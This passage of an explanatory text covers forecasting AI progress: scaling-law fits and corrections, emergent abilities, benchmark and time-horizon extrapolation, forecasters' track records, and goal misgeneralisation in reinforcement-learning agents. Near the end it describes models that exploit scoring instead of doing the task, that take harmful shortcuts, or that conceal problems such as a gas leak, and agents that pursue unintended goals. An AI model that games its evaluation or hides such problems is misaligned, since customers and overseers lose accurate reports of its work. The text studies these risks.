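$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several words could reasonably come next in most sentences. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

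The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 1.94 therefore means this probability is typically e<sup>−1.94</sup>, or about 14%.

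Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, a total that researchers call compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between more parameters and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the compute used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

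### A correction to the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got different constants:

| | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* | Loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |

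The original team had averaged the errors of the fit instead of adding them up, so its software stopped searching for better constants too early. Rounding also made the fit worse. The unrounded *β* was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 increases the third term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The two sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but different best ratios of training tokens to parameters. With the published constants, limited text adds twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited parameters do, and the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. With the refitted ones, the two limits add about the same amount and the best ratio is about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and the results of the original team's two other methods. The lowest loss that any amount of training could reach also differs, at 1.69 with the published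 constants and 1.82 with the refitted ones.

### How far loss forecasts reach

Loss forecasts have nevertheless succeeded even when based on models trained with far less compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, based on models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, and it was very accurate. Delphi is a more recent example, an open collection of models trained by one recipe at many sizes. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the team registered a forecast for the largest one in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the model itself and was within 0.2% of the final loss.

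In both cases the developers had worked to make training behave the same way at every size. Fitting the formula to whatever small runs are available can give much less accurate forecasts. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of the loss for Delphi's seven larger runs. The standard formula, fitted to 81 smaller runs, was off by 0.149 on average, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. A predictor that learned to correct the formula's errors was off by 0.009, although the true losses were already public by then.

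An error of 0.149 is large because the loss falls slowly as compute increases. With the refitted constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.05 would take between eight and nine times as much compute.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much the constants can vary without making the fit worse. For each of four real collections of models, including Delphi, they ran the standard fitting procedure and then searched for other constants that fitted the same data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But even in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates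 that differed by a factor of about 75. A developer should therefore report a range of curves instead of a single one.

### Why smooth loss can hide sudden ability

Suppose that repairing a burner takes ten steps and the customer needs correct advice on all of them. As with ten sums in one question, the chances multiply if the steps are independent:

| Accuracy on each step | All ten steps right |
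|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

As models grow, their accuracy on each step of a cooker repair could rise steadily while their success rate on the whole repair stayed near zero and then rose sharply. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete a ten-step repair about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 repairs, it would usually score zero, the same as a model that knew nothing about cookers.

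### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't, and concluded that simply extrapolating from small models' scores can't predict such abilities.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might be an artefact of the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument as being that all-or-nothing scores produce sharp jumps, while the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens improve smoothly. The GPT-3 results on three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues reported fit this account fairly well. If every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, success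 rates of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%, a trend that a forecaster tracking single digits could have extended.

Wei's side can answer that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a customer whose repair has nine correct steps and one wrong one still has a broken cooker. A smooth measure also helps a forecaster only if somebody chooses it before the jump and knows how to convert it into the final score. If steps were independent and equally hard, a model with 95% accuracy per step would complete 77% of five-step repairs but only 36% of twenty-step ones. The forecaster would therefore need to know how many steps a repair takes, and real steps rarely meet those conditions.

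For tasks like these, the two sides mostly agree about the facts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it no longer appears suddenly under a finer measure. The answer matters little to a forecaster, who can use the finer measure either way. Abilities that still appear suddenly under a finer measure are harder to forecast.

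### Abilities that depend on luck

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such cases by training hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. When tested on 40-digit numbers, the models at many sizes split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

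The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump where the next model happened to fall into the successful group. The successful and unsuccessful models still formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could not explain the split.

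They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The loss on the answers also split into two groups. A model three times larger always learned the format.

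*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) attributes sudden gains in ability to models learning particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when predicting the next one. In ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the gains came when the model learned these patterns, which happened at different times in different runs.

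If this is right, the best possible forecast for some abilities is a probability. Suppose 30% of training runs at a given size would produce a model that can add long numbers. If a company trains only one model of that size, even a perfect forecaster could say only that it has a 30% chance of learning to do so. One failed run also doesn't show that models of that size are too small to learn the skill. In the addition experiments, some models succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did. Nobody trains the largest models often enough to find out how much their abilities vary by chance.

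### GPT-4's coding results and a reality check

OpenAI forecast one of GPT-4's abilities as well as its loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with about 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI measured how often each model solved each problem and averaged the logarithms of these rates. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so the average reflects progress that the ordinary score would barely show. But a rate of zero has no logarithm, so a problem was useful only if the small models solved it at least occasionally. The average followed a smooth curve, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

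Many researchers then tried to predict scores on other tests from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported success. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to link them to the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

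The text used to measure the loss could even change which of two groups of models seemed to learn a task sooner. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational questions to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to learn the task sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. Both comparisons used the same test scores, plotted against different losses.

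Small changes to a test also affected the trend. Scores on a set of common-sense questions showed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices. The 39% figure is the share of tasks that follow one particular kind of curve. A different curve might fit some of the others, so the figure does not mean that forecasts fail 61% of the time. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may help.

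### Leaving out the loss

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, predict the score from compute directly. They treat *Q*, the share of questions a model gets right after a correction for guessing, as a function of compute *C*:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% and *α* is 0.3. Ten times more compute halves −log *Q*, which raises the score to the square root of 0.5, or 71%. A tenth of the compute doubles −log *Q*, which lowers the score to 25%, and a hundredth lowers it to 6%. The curve is therefore S-shaped, with the score rising slowly at first and again near 100%.

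They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the curve separately for each of 12 well-known tests. The fitted curves predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Methods that first predicted the loss and then converted it to a score had about three times the error of the direct method, because the errors in the two steps compounded.

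The fit used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict when an ability will first appear. The fit also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance no matter how much compute they used.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a formula to predict scores. The network was trained on the histories of 144 training runs, including scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes as input the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, then predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve linking loss to score, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the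 true future loss.

The network also had lower errors than the curves on model families that were not in its training data. In another test, Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from its training, although it was still given a model's early scores on those tasks before making a forecast. Its uncertainty estimates were also about right, as 77.6% of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%. But the main comparison omits the simplest baseline, which assumes that a score will stay where it was when the forecast began. That baseline could be hard to beat on tasks where scores barely change during training.

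### The best score that a budget can buy

Two models with the same initial compute can score very differently after fine-tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the best score that fine-tuned models reach at each level of compute, using an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the models' scores. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the curve is at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

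To check the curve, they fitted it to models from one period and measured the share of models from the next period, usually about three months later, that scored below it. On four of the six tests, this share was within 2 points of the expected 98%. On the hard mathematics problems, too many of the newer models beat the curve, because developers had found better ways to train for mathematics. Overall, the error in the share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, which is a useful but not a large improvement. The check tested whether the curve stayed valid over time, but it covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, so it doesn't show whether the curve would hold for larger models.

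### Giving small models hints

All these methods struggle when every small model scores near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier until the small models start to succeed. One way is to show a model the first part of a worked solution, and another is to show the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Scores rise smoothly as the hint gets longer, and a longer hint has much the same effect as more compute. Leaving aside the upper and lower limits on the score, they fit

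$$\text{score}=\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)$$

where *C* is the logarithm of compute, *H* is the size of the hint and σ is an S-shaped function. Suppose that showing half the solution helps as much as 100 times more compute. A small model's score with half the solution then predicts how a model with 100 times more compute would score with no help.

For the Delphi models, van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher. The teacher could see the solution, and they added its scores for each possible next token to those of the small model. Using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, they predicted the largest model's score on GSM8K to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. When they used only one training run at each size instead of several, the average error over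 nine choices of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, as one would expect if scores depend partly on luck.

The method also worked on harder tests and other families of models, where the teacher was unnecessary. Across all of them, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard curves. The standard curves were sometimes far off. One, fitted to two small models that scored near zero, predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. Such forecasts are easy to beat, so the method's 4.3-point error is better evidence for it than its advantage over standard curves. However, the researchers already had the larger models' scores, and only Delphi was designed for this kind of extrapolation.

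### Watching an ability form during training

A developer can also look for signs during training that an ability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with tiny two-layer language models and one simple ability, copying from earlier text. A model with this ability that has already seen the sequence "A B" should predict "B" when it next sees "A".

The models did this with two attention heads, parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. The first head records, for each token, the one before it. The second uses these records to find the earlier "A" and copy the token that followed it. The first head forms before the model can copy, so Howe used its strength as an early sign that copying would develop.

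Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed. They learned to copy after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, and the signal appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. An alarm based on the loss ranked the models just as well by when they would learn to copy, but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then published a fixed forecasting rule and applied it to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all 10 wider models and in 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

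To look for false alarms, Howe also trained 18 models that could not learn to copy, because their training text contained no repeated sequences or because they had only one layer. The signal appeared in none of them, but with so few models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.

Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful on its own. The signal gave a false alarm in all 10 models that could not learn to copy. When Howe also required an early improvement in copying, the false alarms disappeared and the signal gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. In all, Howe tested 33 such models, and the right signal for each language gave no false alarms.

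How long before the ability the signal appeared also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, more than doubled this notice. The signal usually came about 84% of the way to the ability, and this proportion was more stable than the amount of notice. A rule based on it was right for all five models in a further test. But researchers already knew which head comes before copying, and they know of no such sign for most abilities that people worry about. In public models with up to about a billion parameters, the two heads form in the same order, but there are too few repeated runs to test the timing.

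### The distance covered

These forecasts covered very different distances, and each needed some information about the task in advance:

| What was forecast | Compute beyond the data used | What the forecaster needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 10,000 times | Small models trained in the same way |
| Delphi's loss | 300 times | Small models trained in the same way |
| GPT-4's coding results | 1,000 times | Problems that small models sometimes solved |
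| Scores from compute alone | 6.7 times | Small models scoring above chance |
| Scores later in a training run | 5 times | Scores from the first 20% of the run |
| Best scores after fine-tuning | None | Earlier models with similar compute |
| Scores with the help of hints | 1,000 times | A worked solution to every question |
| Start of copying | About 1.2 times | A known warning sign inside the model |

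The shop's supplier could use some of these methods to forecast how well its next model will diagnose faults in cookers, if a gas engineer first wrote the questions and worked solutions. The methods would not reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test.

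## Forecasting what future models will be able to do

The shop's manager is about to sign a three-year contract with a repair company and wants to know what models will be able to do by the time it ends. A scaling law doesn't help much, because it predicts how one training method will perform with more compute. Models three years from now will depend on methods nobody has invented yet, on how much companies spend, and on how efficiently new algorithms use that money. A forecast for a particular date has to account for all three.

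There are two main ways to forecast what future models will be able to do. A forecaster can extend a past trend, assuming that whatever drove it will continue, or collect the judgement of experts, practised forecasters or a crowd. The two overlap, since most people start from a trend and then adjust it.

### The time horizon

Most benchmark scores make awkward trends because they stop at 100%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed a scale without a ceiling in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it:

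1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* the horizon and *β* the steepness. Suppose a model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks and on 80% of 24-minute ones. Then *β* is about 0.6, and the curve predicts success on 23% of eight-hour tasks.

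The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model takes, since the model usually works several times faster than a person. It is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at any single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's time-horizon estimates for three models: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that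 its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours.

In November 2026, METR released a new version that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and considered none of the designs useful.

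### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other domains, using less detailed data. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

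A difference in level matters less than it seems if the growth rate is the same. A horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, a gap that takes a little over two years to close at four months per doubling and almost four years at seven. A difference in growth rate is more serious because the gap keeps widening.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take people mostly affect the estimated time horizons rather than their doubling time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty in these timings matters. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.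 The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Benchmarks appear to overstate the length of task that models can complete in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal records from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. After adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, he estimated about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the lengths people infer from benchmarks. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict, although that is a short period from which to estimate a growth rate.

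The size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. If the manager accepts success about half the time, the same models could handle tasks roughly ten times longer than 16 minutes.

### Why the growth rate matters so much

If a horizon starts at *h*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *d* months, after *m* months it is

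$$h(m)=h_0\,2^{m/d}$$

METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and signs that it had shortened since 2024, perhaps to four months. The table starts from 12 hours and assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 times | 424 hours, or about 11 weeks |
| 5.5 months | 93 times | 1,121 hours, or about 28 weeks |
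| 4 months | 512 times | 6,144 hours, or about 3 years |

Past data isn't enough to determine which row to use. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and it saw no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so a good fit so far doesn't show when growth will level off.

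In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 16 hours by the end of the year, and if it doubled every four months, it would reach 40. Cotra predicted 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, an increase of more than half the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that the forecast was much too low. That conclusion is reasonable, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include both almost no progress and far more than Cotra had predicted for December.

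### The record of past forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

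Todd's own forecasts, some of them made for a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025, were also mostly too low:

| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
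| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

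Todd blames two mistakes in particular. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also underrated small gains at the bottom of a scale. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, three more doublings take it to 32%, but someone who expects it to gain another 2 points each time will predict 10%.

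Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect yet on employment or economic output. The errors are also related, because a single surprise, that the faster trend continued, would make forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons all too low. The record is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the number of misses suggests, and adding a fixed correction to the next forecast could make it too high if progress slows.

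A forecasting contest on 2025 had better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, compares the median forecasts for the end of the year with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
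| Cybench (hacking exercises) | | 62% | 82% |

The median forecasts missed by 1 point on FrontierMath and 13 on OSWorld, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 17 and 48. These forecasters did much better on FrontierMath than Todd later did, but they were looking only a year ahead, and people who enter a contest about AI benchmarks probably follow the subject closely.

The median forecast can be good even when individual forecasts are poor. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was how many human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest by 2027. Carlini (2025) pointed out that many of the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, so it was clear even before the outcome was known that many readers were overconfident.

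### How far one group's forecast moved

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts in the field and revises them often. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027. In December 2025 the group postponed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%.

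*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) cut the assumed doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, which makes the projected horizon after three years 2.7 to 5.5 times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

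On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

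METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

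Something so unexpected should change a forecast, but by how much depends on how far one trusts the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain much of it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

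Anthropic's faster rise may also partly reflect the company catching up with its rivals, as Naam suggests, and the index is Anthropic's own. A range that covers both the older and faster growth rates is safer for the manager than either rate alone.

### What a correct score leaves open

Even if somebody correctly predicts the score of the best model in 2029, the manager still has to work out what the model could do for the shop. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of general capability.

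A score also does not show how the model will get its results. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the score. Two models could therefore have the same time horizon even if one cheats far more often, and a customer may have no reviewer to catch the cheating.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to misbehave, even if its propensity to do so stays the same. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful shortcut in each hour's worth of human work, the chance that it takes at least one is about 1.2% in a 12-hour task and 35% in a 424-hour task. The hourly rate may rise or fall as models improve, and a trend in time horizons can't be used to predict which. Even if a manager knew that the 2029 model could plan and supervise a complete kitchen installation, they would still need to find out whether it would report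 a gas leak that delayed the job.

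## Predicting how training changes conduct in new situations

How a developer trains a future model largely determines whether it would report a gas leak that delayed the job. Several rules of conduct may fit every situation used in training, just as both "green" and Goodman's "grue" fit every emerald observed so far. But which rule the model learns is not random, so experiments may show which kinds training tends to produce.

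### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and software adjusts its parameters so that it earns more of a numerical reward. Researchers often study this with simple video games such as CoinRun, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin, normally at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

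This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nobody could have told from the agent's training record which goal it had learned. A loss of skill, such as forgetting how to jump, would have been easier to notice.

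A forecaster who looked at the training levels could have warned that the two rules were indistinguishable. Once the problem is noticed, the remedy is simple. When the researchers put the coin in random places in even a small share of the levels, the agent went for it much more often. Spotting every such coincidence is harder in real data. If every angry customer in the shop's two years of emails also happened to be entitled to a refund, the model could have learned to give refunds to angry customers.

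### Choices in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents do when several rules fit their training. The agents were small neural networks that learned to find an object in an 8-by-8 maze from a picture of the maze. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

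These agents had only seen one object at a time. Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The 24 test objects made 276 pairs, with 100 mazes for each pair, and included a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training. An agent trained on red crosses might have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, although its training had never rewarded either choice over the other.

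The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, in the same way as chess players get ratings. In the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.7% of the time. This figure covers all 298 agents in the full study, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The result shows that a forecaster who can watch an agent make some new choices can predict many of its others, but not that anyone could predict them from the agent's training alone.

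Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, as earlier work on this type of image network would suggest. For example, an agent trained on red crosses favoured crosses much more strongly than red objects. But an agent trained on red diamonds favoured red objects more strongly than diamonds, so a forecast based on the general pattern would have been wrong for that agent.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mostly strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and created only a weak preference for the new feature. Anyone who predicted that each agent would pursue its most recent training goal would often have been wrong.

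### From training history to preferences

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Give every colour and shape a starting value. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
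2. Take the first training goal and adjust the values in small steps so that the simulated agent reaches this goal more often. The values of features that the network learns easily change faster.
3. If there was a second training goal, repeat step 2 for that goal, starting from the values already reached.
4. Use the final values to predict the agent's choices between new objects.

For objects *a* and *b* with values *v<sub>a</sub>* and *v<sub>b</sub>*, the predicted chance that the agent reaches *a* first is

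$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. When the goal is the only object in the maze, step 2 increases

$$J=P+\tau\,h(P)$$

Here *P* is the chance of reaching the goal, *h* measures uncertainty and is highest at *P* = 0.5, and *τ* sets how much the uncertainty counts. The second term stops the goal's value from rising forever, and *J* is highest when that value is 1/*τ*.

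Suppose *τ* is 2/3, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.5. Suppose also that all values start at zero and that the value of a shape changes twice as fast as that of a colour. The simulation then gives these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Red ring | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the red ring starts training with a value of 0.50 because it is red, so training adds only another 1.00, a third of it to "red" and two thirds to "ring". The value of "cross" does not change, "red" gets stronger, and "ring" ends up weaker than it would have been without the earlier training. Brown and Young saw the same effects in real agents. Although the simulated agent trained on rings last, the formula gives it a 48% chance of reaching the cross first in a maze with a blue cross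 and a black ring, compared with 34% for the ring and 18% for neither.

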